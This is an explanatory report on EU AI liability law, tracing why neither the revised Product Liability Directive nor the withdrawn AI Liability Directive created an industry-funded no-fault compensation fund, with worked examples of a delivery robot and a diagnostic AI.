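# Why the EU's AI liability rules contain no compensation fund

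## What is a no-fault fund, and which funds did EU institutions consider before 2022?

In September 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed two directives on compensation for harm caused by artificial intelligence. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, adopted the revised Product Liability Directive (PLD), which covers software, in October 2024. The Commission withdrew the other, the AI Liability Directive, in 2025. Neither text provided for a no-fault fund, which is paid for by industry and compensates victims without a finding that anyone is liable.

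In 2017, Parliament asked the Commission to study compensation funds for robots, and a few of its members raised the idea again in 2020. They did not all mean the same thing by a fund, and most of the funds in these documents would have paid fewer people than one might expect from the name. Distinguishing five arrangements that are often confused in the debate helps explain why.

### Five ways to pay an injured person

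Compensation claims in Europe mostly rely on fault-based liability. The victim must prove that they suffered damage, that another person acted wrongfully and that this conduct caused the damage. A victim who cannot prove all three bears the loss.

Under strict liability, a named person must pay for damage caused by a risk they run or a product they make, whether or not they were careless. Many national laws apply it to keepers of cars or animals. The victim must still prove the damage and its cause and, in a product claim, that the product was defective.

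Mandatory insurance is meant to ensure that people who are liable can pay, without changing the rules on liability. The law requires people who create a certain risk to buy a policy, and the insurer pays what the policyholder owes. A victim who has no claim against the policyholder therefore gets nothing from the insurer.

A guarantee fund fills gaps in insurance by paying victims in place of a liable person who is unknown, uninsured or insolvent. A no-fault fund pays victims without a finding that anyone is liable. A victim has to show only an injury of the kind the fund covers. In this report, "no-fault fund" means one financed by a levy on industry. The definition specifies the levy because a fund could also draw on taxes, and Parliament's objection in 2020 was to tax funding.

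The revised PLD uses the term "no-fault liability" for manufacturers' strict liability for defective products. The term does not refer to a no-fault fund, since a claimant under the directive still needs a defendant and a defective product.

Suppose a delivery robot runs into a pedestrian on the pavement. The injury costs her EUR 60,000 in lost wages and medical bills. She cannot show that anyone was careless, and the company that made the robot is insolvent. The delivery firm that runs the robot (the "operator" in EU documents) is still in business.

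| Arrangement | Who pays the EUR 60,000 |
|---|---|
| Fault-based liability | The pedestrian bears the whole loss, because she cannot prove wrongful conduct. |
| Strict liability | The delivery firm pays, if the law makes operators strictly liable. If the law names only makers, she has to prove a defect and then claim against an insolvent company, which may yield little or nothing. |
| Mandatory insurance | The insurer of the strictly liable maker or operator pays, despite the maker's insolvency. If the law requires fault, the insurer owes nothing. |
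| Guarantee fund | The fund pays in the maker's place, if the maker is strictly liable and has no insurance. If nobody is liable, the fund owes nothing. |
| No-fault fund | The fund pays once she shows that the robot injured her. |

Mandatory insurance and guarantee funds would help this pedestrian only if the law also replaced fault-based liability with strict liability. She could recover the full sum without a no-fault fund if a solvent delivery firm were strictly liable. A no-fault fund would matter most if the law made only the maker liable and she could prove that the robot hit her but not that it was defective.

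### The motor insurance model

EU law already requires guarantee funds for motor accidents, and nearly every proposal for AI borrowed from them. Under the Motor Insurance Directive (Directive 2009/103/EC), drivers must have liability insurance, and every Member State must have a body that compensates people injured by uninsured or unidentified vehicles. That body must pay at least up to the minimum cover that the directive requires of insurers. Member States may restrict claims for property damage by unidentified vehicles because such claims are easy to fabricate. A 2021 amendment added protection for victims whose claim is against an insolvent insurer.

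The money typically comes from contributions by motor insurers, so insured drivers end up paying for uninsured ones. The motor bodies therefore look like the industry levy that people have in mind for AI, but they cover much less. The directive leaves it to national law to decide who is liable for a crash, and the guarantee body then pays what the missing driver should have paid. A body of this type could help the pedestrian if the robot injured her and disappeared, but not if its owner and insurer are known and national law requires her to prove that one of them was at fault.

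### The 2017 resolution

The European Parliament applied the motor model to machines in its resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* of 16 February 2017. Such a resolution is a request with no legal force of its own. Under Article 225 of the EU treaty, Parliament can ask the Commission for a proposal, and the Commission must give its reasons if it declines.

The members worried that when robots take autonomous decisions, the traditional rules would fail to identify who should pay. They suggested compulsory insurance. Car insurance covers the acts and failures of human drivers, but they thought robot insurance should take account of everyone in the chain with a potential responsibility. A fund could supplement the insurance, as it does for cars, "in cases where no insurance cover exists". The annex, where Parliament set out what it wanted in the proposal, uses the firmer "should" for both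 the insurance and the fund.

So far this is a guarantee fund. But in paragraph 59 the European Parliament also listed solutions for the Commission to "explore, analyse and consider" in its impact assessment, the document that compares policy options before a law is proposed, and some of these went well beyond the motor model:

- The fund would do more than guarantee compensation for damage that insurance did not cover.
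- A manufacturer, programmer, owner or user who contributed to the fund could benefit from limited liability. The same would hold if they jointly took out insurance.
- There could be one general fund for all smart autonomous robots, or a separate fund for each category.
- Contributions could be a one-off fee on placing the robot on the market, or periodic payments during its lifetime.
- An individual number in an EU register would link each robot to its fund, so that anyone dealing with the robot could look up the contributors and the limits of the fund's liability for property damage.

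The limited-liability clause is the most consequential of these. Suppose the law capped liability at EUR 20,000 for a maker that paid into the fund. The pedestrian would collect that much from the maker, and EUR 40,000 would remain. Presumably the fund was meant to pay the rest, because elsewhere in the resolution Parliament insisted that the law should not restrict damages for personal injury merely because a non-human agent caused the harm. But members did not state this, and they named no figure for the cap. Unless the fund had to pay the difference, the clause would only have reduced what makers owed, at the expense of the people harmed.

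The resolution covers the choice between one fund and several in a single line, but both options have drawbacks. A general fund is less likely to run out of money after one bad accident, but makers of harmless robots would subsidise makers of dangerous ones. Separate funds would tie contributions more closely to risk, but each would hold less money. The timing of contributions also matters in a case like the pedestrian's. A one-off fee would already be in the fund when the maker failed, whereas the maker's periodic payments would have stopped.

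It is hard to say whether any of this was a no-fault fund in the sense used here. A fund that does "not only" cover uninsured damage might pay where nobody is liable, and the members' worry about harm with no identifiable responsible party makes that a natural reading. But they never wrote this explicitly, and in the annex they returned to the narrower version. The fairest description is that Parliament recommended a guarantee fund and asked the Commission to consider a broader one.

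People who make, own or use robots were to pay into the fund, and nobody seems to have planned to use tax money for it. Parliament expected its request to have financial implications only if the EU set up a new agency for robotics.

In January, before the vote, Mady Delvaux, who steered the file through the Legal Affairs Committee, presented the committee's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) to the plenary. It contained a recital on a different levy, a tax on the work of robots or a fee for using them, which would have funded support and retraining for workers who had lost their jobs. The resolution that Parliament adopted omits this recital. Because the recital concerned unemployment, its removal is not evidence that members had turned against a levy for accident victims.

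### The Expert Group and the Commission, 2019 to 2020

The Commission had meanwhile asked a group of outside specialists, the Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, whether existing liability law could cope with new technologies. The group published its report in November 2019. It favoured strict liability for operators of some technologies that expose the public to significant harm, with compulsory insurance in certain cases. The compensation funds it discussed were again guarantee funds, for victims who are entitled to compensation under the liability rules but whose claims cannot be satisfied.

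The group made one suggestion that comes closer to a no-fault scheme. Victims of hacking often don't know who attacked them, so they cannot usefully sue even when the attacker's fault is obvious. The experts thought that people seriously injured through cybercrime might receive compensation in the same way as victims of violent crime. Such schemes normally run on public money, however, and the suggestion would not have covered a pedestrian hit by a robot that nobody had hacked.

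On 19 February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper on AI, which set out its plans for regulating the technology, together with a report on safety and liability. In the report it asked for views on strict liability for AI applications with a specific risk profile, and on combining it with compulsory insurance, as in the motor rules. Neither document proposed a compensation fund. The Commission was evidently thinking about liable people who cannot pay, and insurance deals with most of those cases. The motor system also has guarantee bodies because some drivers are uninsured, but the Commission left that part of the model out of its consultation.

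### The 2020 resolution

Parliament returned to the subject the same year with its own full draft regulation. Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, wrote the first version for the Legal Affairs Committee. In the draft report *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (Voss, 2020), dated 4 May, he proposed strict liability and compulsory insurance for those who deploy high-risk AI systems. He opposed a European compensation mechanism "funded with public money".

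Voss argued that publicly funded schemes would put an unnecessary burden on taxpayers and were superfluous, because insurers were already developing new products and would come up with an adequate one wherever a need arose. He also warned that people were using "hypothetical scenarios" to lobby for additional public systems. For a true catastrophe, which he compared to a large terrorist attack, he said Member States could set up temporary special funds, as they had done before.

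The taxpayer argument doesn't apply to a fund that industry pays for. The insurance argument does, because if the market covers every risk, a fund is unnecessary whether a levy or taxes finance it. But that coverage was a prediction, and Voss himself conceded that insurers lacked good historical data on claims involving AI. The argument also concerns only insurable liabilities, and even an insurance market that works perfectly pays nothing to someone who has no liable person to sue.

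Members of three committees tabled 588 amendments, which are collected on Parltrack, a website that tracks the Parliament's files. One of them was before the Transport Committee on 18 May 2020, while it was preparing an opinion for the Legal Affairs Committee. It called for "a compensation fund pooled in by manufacturers" to guarantee against damages, especially from high-risk AI applications. The proposal was a single sentence and did not specify a contribution rate, a limit on payments or whether a victim would first have to establish that someone was liable, so it could have become either a no-fault fund or a guarantee fund.

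Other amendments in the Transport Committee point to the wider version. One suggested no-fault insurance for damage by autonomous vehicles. Another called for swift compensation "regardless of the chain of liability", so that victims would be paid without waiting for the companies involved to settle who was responsible. Such early payment is much of the appeal of a no-fault fund.

The main proposal for a fund in the Legal Affairs Committee was an amendment that Parltrack lists among those of Evelyne Gebhardt, who followed the file for the Socialists and Democrats. It provided that a guarantee fund "shall" supplement liability insurance where no cover exists, in almost the same words as the 2017 annex, but did not specify who would finance it. Gebhardt's amendments also deleted the recital on temporary national funds, so a permanent fund would have replaced them. They deleted the duty to insure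 as well, so the fund would have supplemented insurance that the article no longer required.

The European Parliament adopted the resolution *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020) on 20 October 2020 by 626 votes to 25, with 40 abstentions. None of its 28 paragraphs includes the manufacturers' fund, and the article on insurance contains no supplementary fund. The resolution places liability on operators. Operators of listed high-risk systems would be strictly liable and would have to carry insurance. Operators of other systems would be liable for fault, which the court would presume unless they disproved it.

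Operators would also have taken on part of a guarantee fund's role. If a third party such as a hacker tampered with an ordinary AI system and could not be traced or could not pay, the business operating the system would have had to compensate the victim. In the motor insurance system, a collective body covers that kind of loss.

Two kinds of fund remained in a recital, the non-binding part of a law that explains its purpose. The recital encouraged governments to create temporary national funds for exceptional cases where compensation far exceeded the regulation's maximum amounts, such as an event causing collective damages, an example that came from an amendment in the Legal Affairs Committee. Special funds could also cover harm caused by an AI system that was not yet on the high-risk list and so had no compulsory insurance. The members did not say where the money would come from.

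The maximum amounts made such funds more important than they look. Voss had proposed a ceiling of EUR 10 million for death and injury from one operation of one system, but the plenary text set it at EUR 2 million. Suppose a self-driving bus injures 50 people who lose EUR 100,000 each, a total of EUR 5 million. Voss's version would have compensated them in full. The adopted clause on multiple victims reduces each payment in proportion until the total fits the ceiling, so each person would get EUR 40,000 and EUR 3 million of losses would remain uncompensated. (The drafting is unclear, because the ceiling refers to harm to "an affected person" while the clause on multiple victims treats it as a total.) If the ceiling is a total, Parliament widened the gap in compensation and left national governments to decide, after the accident, whether to fill it.

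In paragraph 25, the European Parliament still rejected a European fund, stating that a compensation mechanism at Union level, "funded with public money", was not the right way to fill insurance gaps. Voss had left new cover to the insurance market, but Parliament had lost much of its confidence in that alternative. It now thought that leaving mandatory insurance entirely to the market would probably produce a one-size-fits-all approach with disproportionately high premiums, and would push operators towards the cheapest policy instead of the best cover. It wanted the Commission to work with insurers on better data and new kinds of policy.

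Paragraph 25 of Parliament's 2020 resolution rejects only an EU-level fund paid for with public money. It does not cover national funds, or funds at any level that are financed by a levy. A manufacturers' fund proposed in May was gone by October, but this may not have been a deliberate refusal. The proposal came from a committee that was only giving an opinion, and a single sentence among 588 amendments could easily have been dropped without much debate. The reason Voss gave that holds up best, the burden on taxpayers, does not apply to a levy. In 2017, Parliament had requested a study of a fund with contributions from manufacturers and owners. The 2020 resolution cites that request in its preamble without repeating or withdrawing it, so the request still stood.

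## What does the revised Product Liability Directive cover, and does it allow national funds?

The revised Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective software, including AI systems. It also allows each Member State to set up its own compensation fund, under a clause the Commission had not proposed.

*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. The 1985 directive continues to govern older ones. An AI system released earlier could still come under the new rules if an update or its own continuous learning substantially modifies it, because a substantially modified product counts as new.

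### How a claim works

Software counts as a product whether it is installed on a device or runs in the cloud, and its developer counts as the manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects.

An injured person can claim against the manufacturers of the product and of any defective component. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, she can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If there is neither, she can claim against the company that stores and ships the product. Distributors and some online platforms become liable if they fail to name one of these businesses, or their own supplier, within a month of her request. Where several businesses are liable, she can recover the full amount from any of them.

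Under the directive, all these businesses are "economic operators", but that term does not include the operator in this report's sense, the person who runs the AI system. The pedestrian hit by a delivery robot therefore has no product claim against the delivery firm unless the firm had substantially modified the robot. Since the robot's maker is insolvent, she would have to find a solvent manufacturer of a defective component, or an importer if the robot came from abroad.

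A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider, among other things, the product's cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after release. A manufacturer that designs a product capable of developing unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this behaviour causes, so a developer can't escape liability merely because nobody programmed the AI to behave that way.

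The claimant still has to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link. Once she has made her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court then presumes that the product was defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose the evidence;
- the product breached mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

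If the product was defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court also presumes the causal link.

The presumption that matters most for AI applies when technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult. The claimant then needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. She does not have to explain how the AI system works, or why its workings make her case hard to prove. The European Parliament (2023) wanted to presume a defect whenever one was "possible", but the final text kept the Commission's higher threshold. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

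The manufacturer can also rely on the development risk defence, by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so proving the manufacturer's own ignorance does not meet it. The defence is narrower for software than for most physical goods because it takes into account the whole period in which the manufacturer controls the product, and a manufacturer that can still send updates still controls it.

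A victim has three years to sue from the day she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable business. Her claim expires in any case 10 years after the product reached the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to emerge.

Article 15 prohibits national laws and contracts that limit liability towards the victim, including by setting financial ceilings. This rules out one idea from Parliament's 2017 resolution, limited liability for businesses that pay into a fund. A national fund can supplement what a manufacturer owes for a defective product but can't replace any of it.

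### What the directive leaves out, and what it costs

The directive covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and the destruction of data. It protects only natural persons. Several harms that people often associate with AI are missing:

- pure economic loss, meaning financial loss that does not result from an injury or from damage to property or data, such as savings lost through a faulty investment tool;
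- discrimination, for instance by recruitment software;
- privacy infringements;
- damage to property used only for work, or to data used for work.

Victims of these harms may have claims under other laws, but an AI developer's strict liability under the revised PLD does not help them.

The Commission expected the directive to produce few extra claims. Its *Impact Assessment Report* (2022) estimates that between 209 and 452 product liability cases reach court each year across the EU, and that parties settle another 1,255 to 3,165 out of court. These figures cover every kind of product, and very few cases had involved software or other new technologies. The court figure is a rough estimate, scaled up by population from case numbers in five countries.

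Of 798 claims made between 2000 and 2016, about 60% succeeded. If the same rate applies to the estimates above, roughly 590 to 1,450 claims fail each year. Parliament noted in its amendments that 53% of rejections came from problems in proving the defect or its link with the damage. The number of failed claims is not a reliable forecast of a fund's workload, because some of them deserved to fail and a fund with easier conditions would attract people who now never claim.

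The Commission's summary table understates the additional insurance cost of its preferred option, which combined wider coverage of software with easier proof. The table gives EUR 4.35 million to EUR 8.69 million a year, but that is for the wider coverage alone. Easier proof adds EUR 14.35 million to EUR 28.71 million, and officials wrote that the costs of the two parts were cumulative. The total is therefore EUR 18.70 million to EUR 37.40 million a year, about four times the printed figure.

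The table understates the benefits in the same way. Victims should receive between EUR 0.35 million and EUR 65.67 million a year in additional compensation, a range too wide to indicate much more than the order of magnitude.

Even the corrected insurance cost would add only about 5.6% to the EUR 333 million to EUR 667 million that officials attributed to strict product liability in 2021. They did not estimate the cost of a fund, so the cost of insurance cannot be compared with it.

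### Article 8(5)

Recital 2 is better read as a reason for preferring strict liability to fault-based liability than as a rejection of compensation funds. It calls liability without fault the "sole means" of adequately addressing the fair apportionment of risk in modern technological production. But the 1985 directive had a nearly identical recital, and at that time the alternative was fault-based liability. Nobody was proposing to replace strict liability with a fund. Recitals also aren't binding, and the binding text contains a clause that would make little sense if strict liability were enough in every case.

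Article 8(5) of the revised directive allows Member States to use existing "sectoral compensation schemes" or establish new ones. These schemes can compensate victims who would otherwise get nothing because nobody can be held liable under the directive, or because the liable persons are insolvent or no longer exist. The money should "preferably" not come from public revenue.

The part about insolvency describes an ordinary guarantee fund, but the part about cases where nobody can be held liable goes further. It still does not describe a no-fault fund, because the scheme compensates people only for damage "caused by defective products".

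Article 8(5) of the revised directive says national compensation schemes should preferably not be funded from public revenue, but this preference is not binding, and Recital 41 leaves the choice of public or private funding to each Member State. A government could therefore finance its scheme from taxes, a levy on AI developers or both.

Recital 11 leaves more room for national funds because it places compensation schemes "outside the context of liability regimes", such as social security and insurance schemes, beyond the scope of the directive. It gives the example of payments for medicines that cause harm without being defective. A no-fault fund for AI should fit this description if it pays people without deciding who is liable. It would then fall outside Article 3, which generally prohibits Member States from giving victims more or less protection than the directive does. Parliament's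 version of the neighbouring recital would have allowed new insurance schemes only if they did not undermine the product liability system. In the final text, that condition applies to special liability systems for medicines but not to schemes outside liability law.

A national fund could also recover some of the money it pays to victims. Article 5 allows a person who has taken over a victim's rights under national law to bring the victim's claim. A fund could therefore pay a victim quickly and then sue the manufacturer, though it would face the same problems of proof and defences as the victim would.

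### Who added the clause, and why

The clause came from Parliament. The Commission's proposal does not mention compensation schemes in its article on liable businesses, which is reproduced in EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2022)495* (2022). Parliament's committees on the internal market and on legal affairs added the clause to their joint report, which they approved in October 2023 by 33 votes to 2. A European Parliament (2023) table from the same month compares the three institutions' texts, and the matching recital appears only in Parliament's column. After the negotiations, Parliament said in its press release *Deal to better protect consumers from damages caused by defective products* that its members had "insisted" on the point.

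The committees originally wrote that national schemes "shall not be funded by public revenues", and the negotiators softened this to "preferably not". The most likely explanation is that national governments did not want EU law to dictate how they spent their own budgets, which would also explain the free choice in recital 41.

Parliament's reasons for wanting the clause are less clear. The explanatory statement accompanying the committees' report discusses the fair allocation of risk in general terms and does not mention compensation schemes. The press release introduces the clause straight after the rule that there must always be a liable business in the EU, which suggests that members saw it as a backstop for cases where that rule fails.

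The origin of the condition on funding is clearer. Parliament had objected to a publicly funded EU mechanism in a 2020 resolution, and Axel Voss, who wrote the first draft of that resolution, was among the 33 members who voted for the 2023 report. By then the objection to taxpayers' money had become a condition on national schemes. A levy on industry is an obvious way to meet that condition, but members did not mention one, and they left national governments to decide whether to have a scheme at all.

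The plenary approved the negotiated text in March 2024 by 543 votes to 6, with 58 abstentions, according to Parltrack.

Article 8(5) probably didn't give governments a new power. In an annex to the 2022 impact assessment, the Commission had already said that national insurance schemes and compensation funds were compatible with the directive because they are not liability rules. But the clause does remove any doubt about schemes specifically for defective products, where it would be easiest to argue that there is a conflict with Article 3.

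### A defect nobody could have discovered

Suppose a hospital uses an AI system to read scans, and the system misses a patient's tumour because of a flaw that no known test could have revealed. The hospital's staff did nothing wrong, but the delay in treatment costs the patient EUR 200,000 in care and lost income.

The system is a product and its developer is the manufacturer. The patient obtains the system's logs through disclosure, and the court accepts that the case is too complex for her to prove the defect in full. She shows that a defect is likely and that it probably delayed her treatment, so the court presumes both. The developer then proves that even the most advanced knowledge could not have revealed the defect at any time while it controlled the system. She therefore recovers none of the EUR 200,000 under the directive.

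Article 8(5) probably covers her case. The development risk defence exempts a business from liability for damage "caused by a defective product", so the product still counts as defective even though nobody has to pay. Any importer or distributor could use the same defence. She therefore meets the article's condition that the victim has failed to obtain compensation because none of the businesses can be held liable.

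The article is not limited to cases where the liable business cannot be identified. Parliament's press release does refer to cases where such a business "cannot be identified", which could support a narrower reading that excludes this case, because the developer here is identifiable. But a press release is weak evidence against the wording of a law.

Small changes to the facts alter the answer:

| Why the patient gets nothing from the developer | Could an Article 8(5) scheme pay her? |
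|---|---|
| The developer is liable but insolvent, and no other business is liable. | Yes. The article names insolvency. |
| Nobody could have discovered the defect. | Probably. The product is defective, but nobody is liable. |
| She cannot show that a defect is likely. | Doubtful. The scheme covers damage from defective products, and the article does not settle who decides whether there was a defect, or by what standard. |
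| The system was as safe as anyone was entitled to expect, and she was one of the few patients it fails. | No. There is no defect. |

A scheme like the one described in recital 11 could pay her in all four cases. The last row may matter most for medical AI, because a diagnostic system can perform very well overall and still miss some tumours. If its developer discloses the error rate and doctors accept it, a patient will struggle to show that she was entitled to expect better.

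A government concerned mainly about undiscoverable defects could instead abolish the defence. Article 18 allows Member States to do this for specific categories of products if the measure is proportionate and serves a public interest. They must notify the Commission and then wait up to six months for its opinion. Without the defence, the developer in the example would owe the full EUR 200,000. A fund would spread the cost among its contributors and would still pay if the developer became insolvent, but it would put less pressure on the developer to look for hidden flaws.

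### Medicines as a model, and the state of national law

The closest existing model is Sweden's insurance for injuries caused by medicines, which the Commission described in 2022 together with similar schemes in Finland and Norway. Patients can receive compensation for harm caused by a medicine without proving fault or a defect. Health systems and social security cover basic losses throughout the EU, and the insurance covers losses beyond these. The Commission did not explain who finances the scheme, so its account supports the Swedish test for payment but provides no evidence for or against a levy.

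Almost half of the Member States also have funds for injuries from vaccines. The Commission explained these funds by saying that vaccines greatly benefit society but gravely harm a few people. Supporters of a fund for medical AI could make the same argument.

The Swedish test would help the patient in the example, but less than it helps someone who has a reaction to a drug. She would no longer need to argue about defects or the state of scientific knowledge. Even with a no-fault fund, she would still have to separate the harm caused by the late diagnosis from the harm the tumour would have caused anyway.

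The word "sectoral" in Article 8(5) also fits medical AI better than AI in general. A government could plausibly extend a medicines scheme to diagnostic software. A single fund for delivery robots, chatbots and scan readers would cover many sectors, so it would be easier to justify under recital 11 than under Article 8(5).

Member States have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*). They can comply without creating a compensation scheme. In March 2025, during transposition, the U.S. Chamber Institute for Legal Reform (2025), an American business advocacy group, sent notes on the directive to a Dutch government consultation, including a heading on creating a national sectoral scheme.

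As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether any Member State has created a scheme that could cover AI or extended an existing one to do so. Such a scheme could exist without having been announced, because Article 8(5) has no notification procedure like the one for abolishing the development risk defence, and a government could extend an insurance or social security scheme without changing its product liability law.

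## Why was the AI Liability Directive withdrawn, and what would a fund add to the law that remains?

The European Commission withdrew the AI Liability Directive in 2025, saying that the EU institutions were unlikely to agree on it. That was a fair judgment, but the Commission gave up before Parliament had voted, at a time when it was also cutting digital regulation. As a result, people who have to prove fault still depend on national law. A no-fault fund would help some of them, mainly those with physical injuries, but would do little for victims of discrimination.

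### From the updated text to the withdrawal

The directive would have allowed courts to order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, to presume that a defendant's fault had caused the harm. The European Parliament suspended work on it until the EU had adopted the AI Act, its safety law for AI systems. In July 2024 the Commission sent a new version that matched the Act's wording, according to Parliament's timeline of the file. In the updated text (Council of the EU, 2024), the Commission argued that national fault rules were unsuited to AI, because victims could face very high up-front costs and much longer proceedings.

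According to a post on LexBlog, many governments wondered whether they needed a second directive when the revised PLD already covered software. Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee had meanwhile asked the European Parliamentary Research Service for its own assessment of the proposal. The service published the assessment, written by the law professor Philipp Hacker, on 19 September 2024.

*Proposal for a directive on adapting non-contractual civil liability rules* (Hacker, 2024) criticised the Commission for overlooking policy options and for a thin cost-benefit analysis, especially of strict liability. It recommended replacing the directive with a regulation on software liability, which would apply directly in every Member State. According to Linklaters' *Tackling AI liability*, one option Hacker thought the Commission had neglected was strict liability with a cap on what the defendant owes.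 The study's official abstract does not mention a fund, although one could cover the part of a large loss that a cap leaves uncompensated.

Members of the Legal Affairs Committee still disagreed about the directive in December 2024. Axel Voss, who was in charge of it, planned to publish a draft report in June 2025 and expected a final vote in February 2026. But on 11 February 2025, the Commission listed the proposal for withdrawal in its annual work programme because it saw "no foreseeable agreement". It said it would assess whether to present another proposal or take a different approach.

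Governments and members of Parliament had six months to object. Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission confirms ditching of AI liability and patents proposals*, reported that some did, without success. The Commission met on 16 July 2025 and published the formal notice of withdrawal in the EU's Official Journal on 6 October, according to *European Commission Withdraws Proposals on Assignments of Claims and AI Liability* (2025), a blog post from EAPIL, an association of private international lawyers.

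### Who wanted the directive, and did anyone ask for a fund?

Europe's insurers thought the revised PLD had already extended liability a long way. In *Updated key messages on AILD*, their federation, Insurance Europe, also opposed mandatory insurance, which it said works only in mature and homogeneous markets, and insisted that insurers be free to set their own terms. This weakens Voss's 2020 argument against a public fund, that insurers would supply suitable cover wherever a need arose. Insurers may supply that cover, but they oppose a law requiring anyone to buy it.

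Industry's side argued mainly about competitiveness. Marques da Silva reported in *Will loss of AI-specific liability rules leave victims without redress?* that critics said too much regulation was holding European companies back. Brando Benifei, a centre-left member who had helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, replied that the real obstacles were scarce capital and computing infrastructure. He called the withdrawal "disappointing" because it created legal uncertainty.

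Civil society organisations protested in an open letter to the Commission and asked for a robust liability framework, as Cristina Frattone recounts in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025). Voss also wanted to continue, but his own group, the centre-right EPP, joined the liberal Renew group and the far-right Patriots in rejecting the proposal in the Internal Market Committee, according to Bird & Bird's *Proposed EU AI liability rules withdrawn*. In May 2025 the committee called the directive premature and unnecessary. Among governments, Poland, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2025, had expressed interest in continuing.

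The dispute over the directive was about whether Europe needed another liability law. Neither Parliament's timeline nor the accounts by Kroet and Verfassungsblog record anyone asking for a fund.

### Disagreement or deregulation?

A good deal of evidence supports the official reason for the withdrawal. The Council had held only preliminary discussions in more than two years, many governments doubted the directive was needed, and a parliamentary committee wanted to reject it. Verfassungsblog and Maastricht University's *The Withdrawal of the AI Liability Directive* both say the proposal was in trouble in Europe before American pressure became an issue.

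But slow progress is weaker evidence of deadlock than it seems, because the institutions had put the directive aside for the AI Act and had resumed work only seven months before the Commission gave up on it. The Commission also used the phrase "no foreseeable agreement" for a proposal on patents, even though Parliament had already agreed its position on that proposal. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, defended the withdrawal by saying that Member States would have applied the directive "in different ways". That objection concerns the directive's design, not whether agreement was possible, and a regulation of the kind Hacker recommended would have partly addressed it.

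Competitiveness concerns explain the timing better. Kroet places the withdrawal within the Commission's simplification agenda, and Mondaq's *EU Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive* notes that the same work programme dropped several other proposals, including a long-delayed regulation on electronic privacy. That same week, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen promised to "cut red tape" at the AI summit in Paris.

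US Vice President JD Vance criticised European regulation at the summit, and some people suspect that he influenced the decision. Tiemo Wölken, a German Social Democrat in the European Parliament, pointed out that the withdrawal came after Vance and von der Leyen had met there, though the timing alone is weak evidence of influence. Wölken asked for the Commission's internal documents and sued when he did not get them.

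The most likely explanation is that disagreement made the directive easy to abandon, and the simplification agenda gave the Commission a reason not to wait another year for Parliament's vote. Both would also be reasons against an EU-wide levy on industry, but the Commission was not deciding whether to create one.

### What victims lost

Unlike the revised PLD, the AI Liability Directive would have helped with claims against professional users and consumers (Hacker, 2022, *The European AI Liability Directives*). It could have applied to purely financial losses and violations of fundamental rights if national law allowed compensation for them.

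A job applicant who suspects that recruitment software rejected her because of her ethnic origin has no claim under the revised PLD. Under the withdrawn directive, she could have asked a court to make the employer or the developer disclose how the system worked. EUbusiness gives discrimination in recruitment as an example of a claim the directive would have made easier. She now depends on her own country's rules of evidence. The EU had still not harmonised fault liability for AI at the start of 2026, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026).

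The withdrawal matters less for the victims in the earlier examples. Under the directive, the pedestrian could have obtained records about the delivery robot if it counted as high-risk, but she would still have lost her case if the delivery firm had been careful. The patient with the missed tumour might not have benefited at all if the doctor had looked at the scan and accepted the AI system's reading. Under one recital, the directive appeared not to cover damage "caused by a human assessment" when the system had only provided information or a recommendation. Verfassungsblog suggests that courts could have interpreted this exclusion narrowly, but the patient would still have had to find someone at fault.

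### The alternatives since 2025

Parliament published a second study, *Artificial Intelligence and Civil Liability* (Bertolini, 2025), on 24 July 2025, eight days after the Commission's decisive meeting. In it, the law professor Andrea Bertolini compares four options. He expects plain withdrawal to produce a patchwork of national rules, of which Germany's law on autonomous driving is an early example. He considers adopting the directive unchanged even worse. He argues that national courts would soon prefer rules they already knew, and that having a weak directive in place would make it harder to pass a good one.

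His third option would make those responsible for a high-risk system liable unless they proved they were not at fault. The fourth, which he prefers, is strict liability for high-risk systems. The victim would sue only the operator, who controls the system and profits from it, and the operator could then recover the cost from others in the supply chain. Bertolini also accepts a version in which the AI system's provider and the business deploying it would both be liable.

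None of the four options is a fund. He does mention one in his history of the subject, where he reads Parliament's 2017 resolution broadly and says its fund would cover cases in which no liable party could be identified.

Strict liability would achieve much of what a fund would. If the systems that injured them counted as high-risk, the pedestrian and the patient could both recover their losses from the operator. A post on Verfassungsblog argues that strict liability could be disproportionate for users with no technical expertise, and suggests rules for particular sectors instead. But a strictly liable operator can still go bankrupt, and victims of systems outside the high-risk category would be no better off.

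The Parliament's timeline ends with the withdrawal in October 2025. As of early December 2026, it is unconfirmed whether the Commission has presented the alternative it promised to consider. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still treats it as uncertain whether existing liability law can cope with AI.

### How a fund could work

The most detailed of the designs considered here is in *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2019), which proposes "AI guarantee schemes" modelled on the funds that protect bank deposits. Despite the name, they are closer to no-fault funds than to guarantee funds, because they would pay when nobody is liable. The typical case is harm that nobody could have foreseen, but the schemes would also cover claims too expensive or complicated to bring to court.

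Each sector would have its own scheme, run by an existing regulator. The AI industry would finance the schemes, without money from taxpayers or users. Contributions would be compulsory, since a voluntary scheme would mostly attract the companies most likely to need it. Companies would pay in advance, and riskier ones would pay more. The regulator could base a company's share on the damages its victims might win in court.

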